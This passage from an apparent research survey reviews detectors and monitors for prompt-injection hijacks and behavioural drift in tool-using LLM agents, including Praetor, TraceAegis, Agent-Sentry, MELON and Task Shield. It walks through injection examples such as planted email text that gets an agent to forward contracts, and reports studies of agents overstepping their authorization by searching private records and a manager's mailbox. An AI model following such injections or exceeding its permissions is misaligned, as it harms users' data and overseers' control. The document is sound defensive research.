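- Behavioural boundaries have a weight of 0.20 and cover output length, new kinds of error and how often people intervene.

The index averages the components within each group and adds the weighted averages. It reports drift when the total stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. This makes it poor at detecting changes in tool use alone. If all three tool components fell to zero while every other component stayed at its maximum, the total would be exactly 0.75, and the index would not report drift.

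In 847 simulated workflows, Rath reports drift after a median of 73 interactions, and a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% in drifting systems. These numbers follow from how Rath modelled agents, so they are not evidence about how often real agents drift.

Many agents store facts about their users. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether remembered personal preferences affect real models' choices in unrelated work. In one scenario, the agent remembers that the user likes to skim novels quickly, then chooses "quick" instead of "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue. The benchmark has 105 such scenarios and compares the agent's tool-call arguments when it has no memories, neutral memories or memories that express a preference. The score is the share of important arguments that switch to a worse value than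 the agent chose with no memories.

Across eight models, this share ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with the preference memories, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. These are worst cases, because the team refined each scenario over several attempts to make the effect as large as possible. Some memories also shared wording with the tools. When the team swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 real MCP tools as having arguments that memories could influence in this way. The team tried to induce the effect in 50 of the flagged tools and succeeded in 42, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged ones.

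Only a baseline that includes arguments could detect this effect, and even then a security team would probably have little idea that a stored remark about novels caused it.

Agents can also do more than the user authorised. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. In one example, the user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact's details. An overreaching agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Tool outputs contain hints that make the shortcut attractive, but no instructions to take it. A run counts as drift if any of its calls matches a listed violation.

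The team tested 13 models in 25,207 runs. The models that completed over 90% of tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, and repeated runs gave almost the same rates. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3%, but completed just 27% of the tasks. For 86% of the tasks that the team analysed, at least one run succeeded without a violation, so overstepping was usually avoidable. However, the tasks are imperfect, as a human check of 20 found that the permitted route was feasible in only 70%. When the team put Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a framework that separates planning from acting, its drift rate fell from 0.61 to 0.08, but it also completed far fewer tasks.

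An agent searching a manager's mailbox looks much like a hijacked run, and an action monitor should probably flag both. But flagging both lowers precision if the aim is to find injections. Suppose one session in 100 involves such overreach and one in 1,000 is a hijack. A detector that flagged every case of both, and nothing else, would have a precision of only 9% for hijacks. The other alerts would still be useful, but would need a different response.

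### How long a baseline stays valid

If an agent uses ten servers from the registry, and they change independently at Bharti's average rates, the chance that at least one record changes within 30 days is roughly 72% (1 − 0.881¹⁰). For descriptions alone it is about 29%. (Multiplying is valid here because the ten servers are different, whereas the misleading calculation multiplied over days for the same servers.) A month-old baseline for such an agent therefore probably predates a published change, while a baseline for an agent with one well-established server could last for several months. The model would change less often, about once every 14 months at the average rate Chauvin and colleagues found, though some providers make changes much more often.

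The true lifetime could be longer, because many registry changes are routine version updates that may not affect how an agent behaves. It could also be shorter, because other changes, such as new code behind an unchanged description, don't appear in the registry.

Nobody appears to have measured how often live tool lists and input formats change across a large population of servers over a fixed period, which would be the most useful figure. Bharti names this as the largest gap in the registry study. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) comes close, since it probes the same live servers month after month, but it records which version of the protocol they support. There is also no measurement of how much ordinary users' traces change after a known update to a tool or model, so nobody can tell how many of the changes in these studies would mislead a detector. How often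 divergence occurs without an attacker is also unknown, because Rath simulated it, and Dabas and colleagues and Cao and colleagues designed their tests to provoke it.

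## Experiments on detectors that learn from recorded runs

Studies of registries and model providers show how much changes around an agent, but they don't involve detectors. Researchers who build detectors from recorded runs have mostly tested them with fixed tools. Among the designs described here, only Praetor has a published test with replaced tools.

### How recorded runs become a baseline

The traces often come from a gateway, software that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call. The developer reduces each trace to a simpler description, such as the order of the tool names, and stores what the descriptions have in common as the baseline. The detector then reduces each new trace in the same way and flags it if it fits the baseline poorly.

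A baseline built only from normal traces can't establish where normal behaviour ends. If a support agent read one to three tickets in each recorded session, the traces don't show whether reading 50 would be acceptable. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) cites a general result from 1967 that permitted examples alone are not enough to identify the full set of permitted sequences, so the designer has to decide how far to generalise.

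Agents are easier to model than the general case in one way, because the traces in that paper contain only 6 to 42 different actions. The paper proves that an automaton with about one state per action gives estimates whose error is proportional to 1/√n after n visits to a state. The error after 10,000 visits is therefore a tenth of the error after 100. A newly added tool has very few visits, so its estimates will be the least accurate in the baseline.

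### An automaton of permitted calls

Forrest and colleagues built their baseline from short sequences of a program's system calls. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) applies the same idea to tool calls. Dang's system, Praetor, is a firewall that checks each call before it runs. Praetor's baseline is a finite automaton, a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them.

Dang's example is a customer-service agent with three tools, whose normal sessions call read_ticket, then write_summary, then send_email. Praetor makes a state out of each tool name and up to three tool names before it. The normal session therefore gives three states:

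1. read_ticket, with nothing before it
2. write_summary, after read_ticket
3. send_email, after read_ticket and write_summary

Praetor records each observed move from one state to the next, and drops states it has seen too rarely. For each move, it records which arguments are normal. A number must fall within the observed range, widened by 5% at each end, so refunds of 20 to 100 become a permitted range of 19 to 105. For free text, Praetor converts each normal example into a vector and averages the vectors. It then accepts new text that is no further from the average than the furthest normal example, plus a small margin. Fixed categories and arguments with sensitive names, such as file paths, need an exact match.

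Suppose an attacker plants text in a ticket telling the agent to email an outside address immediately. The agent calls read_ticket, which Praetor allows, and then send_email. In the baseline, send_email never directly follows read_ticket, so Praetor blocks the call. If the attacker instead told the agent to write a summary first, the order of calls would be normal, and only the check on the recipient's address could stop the email.

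Now suppose the company adds a harmless tool called lookup_order, so that the agent can check a delivery date before it writes the summary. Praetor allows read_ticket but blocks lookup_order, because no recorded move leads to it. The agent receives an error message, and the session stays in the read_ticket state. The agent might then write the summary without the delivery date, or give up.

Permitting that one move would not fix the problem, because calling write_summary after read_ticket and lookup_order is a different state from calling it after read_ticket alone. The send_email call is also a new state, because its history has changed. Adding one tool has created three new states in a run of four calls, so a reviewer has to approve the whole sequence.

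Removing a tool can cause just as many problems. If the mail tool starts drafting its own summaries and the company retires write_summary, the normal session becomes read_ticket followed by send_email, which is the same sequence that revealed the attack.

### Replacing a fifth of the tools

Dang simulated changes to an agent's tools by replacing a randomly chosen 20% of them. With the old baseline, the share of harmless tasks that failed because Praetor blocked a call they needed rose from 2.0% to 24.0%. Dang then updated the baseline once with 350 new sequences that a person had approved, and the failure rate fell to 3.8%.

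Dang estimates that this takes 8.75 hours of an analyst's time, or 90 seconds per sequence, and says the work is necessary to resist poisoned data. Praetor never adds a sequence to its baseline without approval, so an attacker can't get a new sequence added by repetition alone. This human confirmation could ease the trade-off between fast and slow updating. Based on this test, an agent that changed a fifth of its tools every month would need about one working day of review each month.

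The test used only harmless traffic, as Abbasi and colleagues note in their audit of detector evaluations. It measured how many legitimate tasks a stale baseline blocks and how well an update fixes that. Attacks might succeed more often after the update, because the 350 added sequences give an attacker more permitted routes, but the test did not measure this. It also did not measure whether a reviewer would notice an attack among the sequences awaiting approval, and at 90 seconds per sequence, a reviewer would probably miss some.

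### How well Praetor works before anything changes

For the main tests, Dang used 500 harmless traces from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use runs: 400 to build the baseline and 100 to test it. Two of the 100 harmless tasks failed, which gives the 2.0% above, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7.0%. With a baseline built from 5,000 traces, the failure rate was 0.2%.

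Dang took five kinds of attack from Agent Security Bench, a standard set of simulated agents and attacks, and ran each kind 1,000 times in each of five scenarios. In the three scenarios with a structured workflow, such as customer service, 2.2% of attacks succeeded against Praetor, compared with 12.8% against Aegis, a firewall that keeps no record of the order of calls, and 79.0% with no firewall. Praetor did worse with agents whose work varies more, letting through 8.6% of attacks on a travel planner and 12.6% on a research agent.

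A plain list of allowed tools would also have stopped some of the blocked attacks. In customer service, 42% of the multi-step data extraction attacks called a tool that was missing from the baseline. The share was only 15% for an agent with 45 tools. As an agent gains tools, fewer attacks will fail this way and more will depend on the order of calls and their arguments. Harmless and malicious runs also came from different collections, so part of the separation between them may reflect their source.

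Praetor's results depend heavily on how many earlier calls it tracks. Dang designed attacks that begin with three normal calls. All of them succeeded when Praetor tracked one earlier call, 45% succeeded when it tracked two, and none did when it tracked three. The failure rate of harmless tasks rose to 3.2% with four calls and 7.1% with five, because legitimate sequences became too rare to keep. With a longer history, each new tool can also disrupt more later calls.

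Dang tested attackers who adapt to the firewall, which is unusual in this literature. An attacker allowed 100 trial calls could discover 88% of the permitted moves at a given point, but succeeded in only 1.2% of attacks because the argument checks blocked the rest. Dang concludes that these checks provide most of the protection, but 18% of 500 attack texts reworded with synonyms passed the free-text check. Requiring exact matches for sensitive arguments cut this to 0.4%. That result depends on keeping the list of sensitive arguments complete, so a new tool with an argument called "destination" would need a new entry.

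Praetor is meant for agents with one narrow role, and Dang does not recommend using it alone for open-ended assistants. It also requires that the original traces contain no attacks. Dang proposes recording these traces in an isolated test environment with prepared requests, which keeps attackers out but may miss some of what real users ask for.

### Rules about order and meaning

A detector that compares runs with exact recorded sequences treats two harmless orderings of the same work as different behaviour. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) breaks traces into smaller units to try to avoid this. One test agent directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, uses a second tool to find the matching departments, and then gets a checklist from each department's tool. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs orthopaedics and psychiatry,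 and the agent may call either department's tool first.

TraceAegis first assigns each tool a level based on the earliest position at which it appears in any normal trace, then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all traces. Tools that appear in either order share a level, so the department tools are all on level 3, after the keyword tool on level 1 and the recommendation tool on level 2. TraceAegis then splits each trace into units with one tool per level. The ankle patient's trace becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry, regardless of which department tool was called first.

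Next, a language model reads the arguments and outputs in each unit and writes the conditions for the final action. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one trace and arm pain did in another, the model merges them into a rule that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis checks each new trace in two steps. It first flags the trace if it contains a unit that never appeared in the normal traces. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares the conditions in the new trace with the stored rules, accepting different wording for the same symptom. For example, a trace in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check but fails the second.

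The researchers tested this on the hospital agent and on an agent that handles purchasing requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. Half of the abnormal traces contained new sequences, caused by out-of-scope requests or malicious tool outputs. The other half kept a familiar sequence but broke its logic, for example by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. Many of these anomalies are errors or misuse, so the test covers more than prompt injection.

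With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis had a recall of 96.3% and a precision of 96.7% on the hospital agent, and 93.3% and 93.0% on the purchasing agent. The same model without TraceAegis had a recall of only about 77%. Much of the gain came from the levels, without which precision on the hospital agent fell to 65.0%. On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 traces with a new sequence, but only 130 of the 150 with a familiar sequence and faulty logic. On the hospital agent, new sequences were harder to catch, with 141 detected compared with 148 of the familiar ones.

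Liu and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate, but it can be estimated from their precision, recall and accuracy. These figures are consistent with a test set containing 300 normal traces, which would imply false-positive rates of 3.3% and 7.0% with DeepSeek-V3. With Gemma-3-27B, a much smaller model, the estimate for the hospital agent is 36%. Even at a false-positive rate of 3.3%, if one trace in 1,000 were an attack, only about 3% of flagged traces would be attacks.

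The paper doesn't report whether the normal test traces were separate from those used to build the rules. If they overlapped, the true rate could be higher, because a trace used to build the baseline always passes the first check.

The team also tried TraceAegis on a company's own agent for finding software vulnerabilities, while colleagues attacked the agent. In one attack, text planted in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 manipulated sequences, but the paper doesn't report how many false alarms it raised, which a company would need to know before using it.

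None of these tests changed the tools. If the hospital opened a sports medicine department with its own tool, every trace that used the tool would contain a new unit and fail the first check, even if the referral was sensible. If the hospital closed a department, the old rules would remain, because TraceAegis adds relations between tools as it processes more traces and never deletes any. The old rules would also apply to any later tool with the same name. Liu and colleagues discuss neither problem and list no limitations.

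### Where each argument came from

When the hijacked email assistant forwards contracts to a stranger, the recipient's address comes from the stranger's email and appears nowhere in the user's request. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) uses this kind of information about where values come from. However the attacker words the injection, an address they supply has to enter through content that an outsider could write. An injection that needs no outside value, such as an instruction to delete today's appointments, probably leaves less evidence of this kind.

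To collect this information, Agent-Sentry adds fields to each tool's input format. The agent's model uses these fields to record where each argument came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes the fields before the tool runs. Someone also has to sort the tools in advance into those that take actions, those that retrieve trusted data such as the user's contacts, and those that retrieve content from outsiders, such as emails.

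Each action then passes through up to three layers:

- A classifier estimates the probability that the action is part of an attack, using 17 features such as the share of arguments that came from outsiders. It allows the action if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and passes anything in between to the next layer. Another version replaces the classifier with combinations of 11 handwritten checks.
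- An allowlist holds argument values from earlier harmless runs, such as known recipients. If the values are known and come from trusted sources, the action goes ahead. Otherwise it moves on.
- A language-model judge reads the user's request, the proposed call and a short excerpt of any outside content that supplied an argument, and makes the final decision.

One address in AgentDojo's office workspace shows why the source matters. It is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's chosen recipient in others, so a fixed list of allowed recipients would be wrong for one group of tasks. In the attack, the user asked the agent only to delete a calendar event, and the address came from a tool output. The first two layers do not decide the case, and the judge blocks the email because the user never asked for one.

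Unlike Praetor and TraceAegis, the first layer learns from attacks as well as harmless runs. AgentDojo and AgentDyn have too few tasks to train it, so the researchers used a language model to generate 757 new tasks and 3,734 rewordings for seven agents from those benchmarks. These produced 3,299 harmless and 2,081 hijacked traces. The researchers also ran the original tasks, which produced 126 harmless and 544 hijacked traces.

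| Built from | Tested on | First layer | Harmless runs blocked | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Held-out new tasks | Classifier | 3.6% | 96.8% |
| New tasks | Held-out new tasks | Handwritten checks | 10.7% | 95.3% |
| New tasks | Original tasks | Classifier | 35.6% | 90.9% |
| New tasks | Original tasks | Handwritten checks | 20.9% | 95.0% |
| Original tasks | Held-out original tasks | Handwritten checks | 12.9% | 93.2% |
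| Original tasks | The same traces | Handwritten checks | 4.9% | 94.3% |

The paper's abstract reports the result in the last row, where the system was scored on the same traces used to form its rules. Sequeira and Iqbal explain that this allows a fair comparison with rival systems whose policies also draw on the whole test environment. The held-out rows better indicate how the system would perform on new traffic.

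The jump from 3.6% to 35.6% is the most useful result for agents that change. The agents and their tools were the same in both tests, and the main difference was how users phrased their requests. In the generated tasks, users usually gave at least one important detail themselves, such as the account to pay. In the original tasks, they typically said something like "read the file and pay the bill", so every detail came from outside content, as it would in an injection. Sequeira and Iqbal consider such requests an unrealistic feature of the benchmarks, but real users may well make them, since leaving the details to an assistant is a large part of its appeal. The exact rate is uncertain because the sample was small, with only 11 harmless traces for the shopping agent.

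On the generated tasks, the full system with the classifier sent 3.1% of actions to the judge. The judge alone did about as well as the full system, allowing 98.0% of harmless runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks, but only with a carefully tuned prompt. An untuned prompt lowered these figures to 82.0% and 75.5%. The first two layers therefore seem to add speed and consistency more than accuracy. Sequeira and Iqbal also prefer to use the judge rarely because attackers can manipulate language models that act as judges.

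Agent-Sentry has no published test with a new tool. Its classifier might work better than an automaton in that case, because the classifier's features describe where arguments came from and don't name the tool. But someone would have to decide whether the new tool retrieves outside content, and check the tool's arguments against a fixed list of 21 sensitive names. One of the handwritten checks also raises a warning for any unfamiliar pair of tool and argument, and the allowlist would have no values for the new tool.

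Sequeira and Iqbal expect the system to send unfamiliar behaviour to the judge, and propose regular updates with new traces. That would help, but the test on the original tasks shows that even with the judge, the full system can still block many unfamiliar harmless runs.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. The model reports its own sources and may already be under an attacker's influence when it does. Agent-Sentry compares the reported sources with the actual text of tool outputs, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A convincing fake invoice with the attacker's account number could also deceive the judge. Injections that only change the agent's written reply, such as by adding a false summary, are outside the system's scope.

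### Neural networks trained on normal runs

A neural network can learn to represent normal runs as vectors instead of storing explicit rules. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) uses a recurrent autoencoder, a network that reads a sequence of steps in order, compresses it into one vector, and tries to rebuild the sequence from that vector. Training combines a reconstruction loss, which penalises errors in the rebuilt steps, with a contrastive loss, which brings the vector for the steps close to the vector for the task. An unusual order of steps should then be hard to rebuild, and a plan for the wrong task should have a vector far from the task's vector.

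A language model created the anomalies by inserting illogical steps into valid plans. The resulting plans look confused, whereas a hijacked run can follow a logical plan that serves the attacker. Abbasi and colleagues report that 45.5% of the main test set was anomalous and that the additional test sets, drawn from other sources, contained only anomalies. The additional sets can therefore be used to measure recall but not the false-alarm rate.

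*Skynet* (2026) represents a run as a graph of how work and information pass between agents and tools. It trains only on normal runs and makes its own negative examples by breaking a property that normal runs share, for instance by giving an agent a task outside its role or removing a step that a later one depends on. The network learns to place the original graph close to a harmless variation and far from the broken versions. It can therefore learn something about what anomalies look like without any recorded attacks, provided that real attacks break the same properties.

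Skynet's tests include types of anomaly that were absent from training. But in the tests that come closest to using a new benchmark, the normal and anomalous runs come from different sources, as Abbasi and colleagues point out. A detector could score well partly by recognising the source.

Neither design has a published test with new tools. A network that takes text as input could give a new calendar tool a vector close to those of similar tools from training, which Praetor's automaton can't do. But the vector could also be unlike any in training, and the network's score would then be hard to predict.

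### Learning from labelled attacks

A detector can also learn from both hijacked and harmless runs, like the spam filter in Sommer and Paxson's comparison. Examples of hijacked runs are hard to get because few organisations have recorded many.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain created a synthetic collection called AgentDrift to fill this gap. It has 12,536 traces from email, banking, web, coding and medical agents, all generated by a Llama 3.3 70B model. Abbasi and colleagues give the breakdown:

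- 5,536 hijacked runs, in which the agent may follow the attacker to the end, return to the user's task, or act on the injection only some steps later
- 4,000 ordinary harmless runs
- 1,500 harmless runs that look suspicious
- 1,500 runs in which the agent resisted an injection

Each of the 71,024 steps has a label: benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection. An investigator could use such labels to find out which message caused a hijack and which actions to undo.

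In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a detector of the same name on this collection. It predicts these labels as well as a verdict on the whole trace. The detector converts the text of each step into a vector and adds four features based on the user's known contacts and organisation, such as whether an action involves an unknown recipient. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then processes the whole sequence. Attacks made up 45.0% of the test set, which shared no task templates with the training set.

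DriftNet scored 0.983 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. It located the injection point exactly in 98.7% of hijacked runs. It flagged none of 218 runs in which the agent resisted an injection, and 2.9% of the harmless runs that looked suspicious. DriftNet caught 98.6% of the runs in which the agent returned to its task, while a simpler model that used only surface features caught 11.1%.

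Only 26 errors remained, 12 of them missed attacks. Together with the F1 score, these counts imply an overall false-positive rate of roughly 1.5%. At an attack rate of one in 1,000, about 6% of DriftNet's alerts would be real attacks.

These scores may depend as much on the collection as on the detector. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that a trace's fictional user and company are enough to predict its label with 86% accuracy. They respond that DriftNet's four added features can't exploit this because they contain no identities, but accept that the vectors made from the text could. They also found that nine of the 12 missed attacks contained no readable instruction at the supposed injection point, so some of the remaining errors are probably due to faults in the data.

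DriftNet processes a tool's name as ordinary text, so a new tool does not need its own table entry. Its contact list must stay current, or a new client will look like an unknown recipient. Pinjari and Saint-Germain varied the tasks between training and testing but did not test unseen tools. Abbasi and colleagues later tested unseen tools with their own version of the design.

### When the same task is in training and testing

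How researchers split traces between training and testing can greatly affect a detector's score. Benchmarks often run the same task many times with different models or injections. If a random split puts some of those runs in training and others in testing, a detector can do well by recognising the task.

In MCPShield, a 2026 study of tool-call traffic, Zavrak measured how much a detector's score rises when its training and test data share tasks. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes MCPShield as turning tool descriptions and outputs into vectors, arranging each session as a graph, and comparing several types of classifier, including graph neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. Abbasi and colleagues report that random splits raised AUROC by up to 0.258 compared with splits that shared no tasks. In the worst case, a detector that scored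 0.95 on a random split would score about 0.69 on new tasks.

The cause was a group of features that described the calls without their content, namely the exact tool name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the response. If most training runs of a bill-paying task are hijacked, the detector learns to treat the payment tool, together with a response of a certain length, as a sign of attack. This sign remains reliable in other runs of that task, even though it has little to do with whether the agent followed an injection.

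Sequeira and Iqbal kept all runs of a user task on the same side of the split, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain kept task templates separate, so their results should suffer much less from this problem. But a split by task can still leave the same tools on both sides. A feature that stands for one exact tool name is blank for any tool missing from the training data, and a test that uses only tools from the training data can't show how much the detector relied on that feature.

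## Experiments on checking each action against the user's request

Action monitors compare each call with what the user asked for in the current session, so they don't need recorded runs, which can become outdated. Suppose an administrator gives the email assistant a calendar tool in the morning, and in the afternoon the user asks which of today's invitations clash with existing appointments. Praetor would block the first calendar call because no recorded run contains one. A monitor that reads the request can allow it, since checking the calendar is the obvious way to answer the question.

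Monitors that check actions against the user's request need the request to be specific enough to rule some actions out. Sequeira and Iqbal leave requests such as "pay the bill" out of Agent-Sentry's scope when there are several invoices. Tool names and arguments also have to be informative, because a call to "run_task_7" is harder to judge than a call to "search_calendar". The judge has to be capable and well instructed too. Agent-Sentry's judge missed far more attacks with an untuned prompt.

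### Asking a model whether the action fits

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source security system from Meta and reports that the company already uses it in production. One of its three parts, AlignmentCheck, gives a language model the user's objective, the agent's latest action and a few worked examples, and has it judge whether the agent has moved away from the objective. If the model decides that it has, LlamaFirewall stops the run. The other two parts are PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that screens incoming text, and CodeShield, which looks for insecure patterns in code that the agent writes.

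Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of an agent that plans a beach holiday. A travel review site contains hidden instructions for the agent to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside address. If PromptGuard 2 misses these instructions, AlignmentCheck should halt the agent when it starts summarising the chat, because that is unrelated to planning a holiday.

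Meta's *AlignmentCheck* page describes a monitor that audits the whole trace, including the agent's written reasoning, but Abbasi and colleagues say the monitor reads less than that.

According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the work from the education company DeepLearning.AI, LlamaFirewall as a whole cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%, averaged over ten agent models. In a separate test on Meta's private data, AlignmentCheck alone had a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 2.5%. At those rates, if one in 1,000 cases were an attack, only about 3% of its alerts would be for real attacks. Chennabasappa and colleagues call AlignmentCheck "still experimental".

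A few months earlier, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) introduced Task Shield in *The Task Shield*. It checks whether each instruction contributes to something the user wants, rather than whether the instruction is harmful. In one of their examples, a user wants the preparation steps for spaghetti carbonara from a menu, and the menu's footer contains an instruction for the agent to add recipes and costs for every dish. The instruction isn't dangerous, but the user didn't ask for it.

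A language model first extracts the user's goals from the request. It then extracts every instruction from later messages, including the agent's plans, its tool calls and the tool outputs. For each instruction e and each user goal t, the model gives a score c(e, t) between 0 and 1 for how much e helps to achieve t. Task Shield adds up the scores:

$$C(e)=\sum_{t} c(e,t)$$

An instruction is misaligned if its total score is zero. This cut-off is lenient, since anything that helps even slightly will pass. If the user wants a meeting room, checking which rooms are free gets a high score, although it books nothing. If the user wants to share a budget, searching recent files for it gets a medium score, because the search is reasonable but may fail.

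In the email example, Task Shield can stop the hijack at two points. When the stranger's message arrives, its instruction to forward contracts scores zero against "summarise today's email", so Task Shield passes the message on with a warning and a reminder of the user's goal. If the assistant calls the file-search tool anyway, Task Shield blocks the call and prompts the assistant to reconsider. The run can then continue, so the user still gets a summary.

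Jia and colleagues used the same model as both agent and judge in their experiments on Task Shield. They acknowledge that a weaker judge would probably do worse, and that an attacker could target the judge as well as the agent. The judge reads the attacker's text, which makes such an attack easier. The cost of the extra model calls limited the experiments to one benchmark and one family of models.

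### Running the agent again without the request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the planted text and hardly at all on the user's request, so the agent should take the same action when the request is missing. The method uses this pattern instead of asking a model for a verdict.

MELON therefore runs the agent twice. The original run proceeds normally. The masked run receives the same tool outputs, presented as the contents of a single file, but a neutral prompt replaces the user's request. This prompt asks the model to summarise the file, and to follow any instructions in it first. Before the software carries out a call from the original run, MELON compares it with every call that the masked run has made so far. It turns each call into a short text and then into a vector φ, and raises an alarm if any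 original call c and masked call h are similar enough:

$$\frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(h)}{\lVert\phi(c)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(h)\rVert} > 0.8$$

The email example would go as follows:

1. The user asks for a summary of today's email, and the assistant calls the mail-search tool. The masked run has no messages to act on yet, so there is no match.
2. Six messages come back, including the stranger's. In the original run, the hijacked assistant calls the file-search tool with the word "contract".
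3. In the masked run, the model has the same six messages and no request from the user. It follows the stranger's instruction and also searches for "contract".
4. The two calls match, and MELON stops the agent before the search runs.

The two runs may make the same calls at different times. The original run might open an attachment for the summary before it searches for the contracts, while the masked run starts with the file search. MELON caches the masked run's calls, so it can still find the match when the original run makes its search. The two file searches might also be worded so differently that their similarity falls below the threshold. The next calls should still match, because both send mail to the stranger's address and MELON compares only the recipients for the mail tool.

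If the assistant ignores the stranger, the masked run still searches for contracts but the original run only writes the summary, so their actions don't match. An honest message asking for a signed form by Friday also produces no match. The masked run may try to send the form, but the original run doesn't, because the user only wanted a summary. MELON is designed to detect hijacked runs and not to flag unsuccessful attacks.

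The comparison has to be limited to tool calls. When Zhu and colleagues also compared the agent's written replies, attack success on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%, because the two runs describe the same malicious act in different words. Since only tool calls are compared, MELON can't detect an injection that only changes the reply. Of 66 attacks it missed, 73% worked through text alone, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. In another 15%, the original run used information already in the tool outputs, while the masked run fetched it again, so the calls differed.

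MELON's second run roughly doubles the number of model calls. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the overhead on AgentDojo with a small agent model, Qwen3-4B. MELON used 40% to 58% more tokens than the undefended agent and took 2 to 3.5 times as long, depending on the type of task.

The full title of the MELON paper calls the defence "provable", which refers to a version with n masked runs, each using a different neutral prompt. If the average similarity on harmless actions is μ and the alarm threshold is θ, Hoeffding's inequality limits the false-positive rate to

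$$e^{-2n(\theta-\mu)^2}$$

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and 100 masked runs, the limit is about 0.03%. The formula is correct if the runs are independent and μ is below θ, but μ varies between harmless actions. When the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, every masked run tends to make the same calls as the original. This puts the similarity above the threshold, so adding runs makes a false alarm more certain. The main experiments used a single masked run, so they don't test the guarantee.

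### Tracing an action to the text behind it

Detectors get worse as the text gets longer, and a long session may contain many pages of tool output. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore first finds the passages that seem to have influenced the agent's action, and then has a language model judge only those.

To find the passages, AgentWatcher gives a separate model the request, all the tool outputs and the proposed action. It then uses that model's attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier token when processing a later one. AgentWatcher scores each token of tool output by its average attention weight across the tokens of the action. It finds the run of ten neighbouring tokens with the highest average score, keeps 150 tokens before it and 50 after it, and repeats this to get three excerpts. The judge therefore reads at most 630 tokens of the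 session, regardless of its length.

The judge then receives the excerpts, the user's task, the action and a list of rules. The first rule defines an injection as text that gives the agent instructions and takes control away from the original task. The second exempts benign instructions that the task needs. In the email example, the file search should lead back to the stranger's sentences, which fit the definition and don't qualify for the exemption. The judge gives a short explanation and quotes the planted instruction, which would help an investigator.

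Selecting excerpts made little difference on AgentDojo. When the team gave the judge all of the text, attack success was the same and the agent completed 70% of harmless tasks instead of 71%. Selecting excerpts helped more on some long documents. In a code-completion test, for instance, it cut the success rate of one type of attack from 10% to 3%.

A check takes 8.2 seconds on one high-end graphics processor. Wang and colleagues suggest checking only risky actions, such as shell commands, from a list that the user keeps. Someone then has to decide whether each new tool belongs on the list, which brings back a little of the maintenance the approach was supposed to avoid. MELON has a similar weakness because its rules about which arguments to compare name specific tools. For a new messaging tool, it would compare the full text of each message by default and could miss a match.

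### What the original tests found

The table compares results on AgentDojo under versions of the same attack, in which the planted text is written to look like an important message from the user.

| Design | Agent model | Attacks that succeeded: undefended | Defended | Harmless tasks completed: undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | GPT-4o | 47.7% | 2.1% | 69.1% | 73.2% |
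| Task Shield | GPT-4o-mini | 27.2% | 2.2% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| MELON | GPT-4o | 51.0% | 1.0% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| MELON | o3-mini | 30.4% | 1.8% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| AgentWatcher | GPT-4o | 31% | 1% | 73% | 70% |
| AgentWatcher | GPT-4.1-mini | 45% | 1% | 78% | 76% |
| AgentWatcher | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 1% | 62% | 58% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, so their rows are mainly of historical interest. The other three models came out in 2025 and are also well behind current models.

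All three designs stopped nearly all of these attacks, but the table can't be used to rank them. Attacks on undefended GPT-4o succeeded 31% of the time in one study and 51% in another, a much larger gap than any between the defended agents. The completion rates are also imperfect. *Indirect Prompt Injections*, which analysed AgentDojo and three similar benchmarks, found flawed success measures and software bugs that stop agents from reaching a perfect score.

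Task Shield's increase in task completion from 69.1% to 73.2% amounts to four more tasks out of 97, with one attempt at each. Its reminders of the user's goal may explain the increase. In the same study, repeating the user's request after every tool output raised completion to 84.5%, although 27.8% of attacks still succeeded. Zhu and colleagues added this repetition to MELON, and completion with GPT-4o recovered from 68.0% to 76.3%.

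A detector's response to an alarm also affects whether the user's task gets done. MELON ends the run when it raises an alarm. Under this attack, GPT-4o completed 54% of users' tasks with no defence and 33% with MELON. Task Shield gives feedback and lets the agent continue, and task completion under attack rose from 50% to 70%.

### When the user wants the agent to follow instructions

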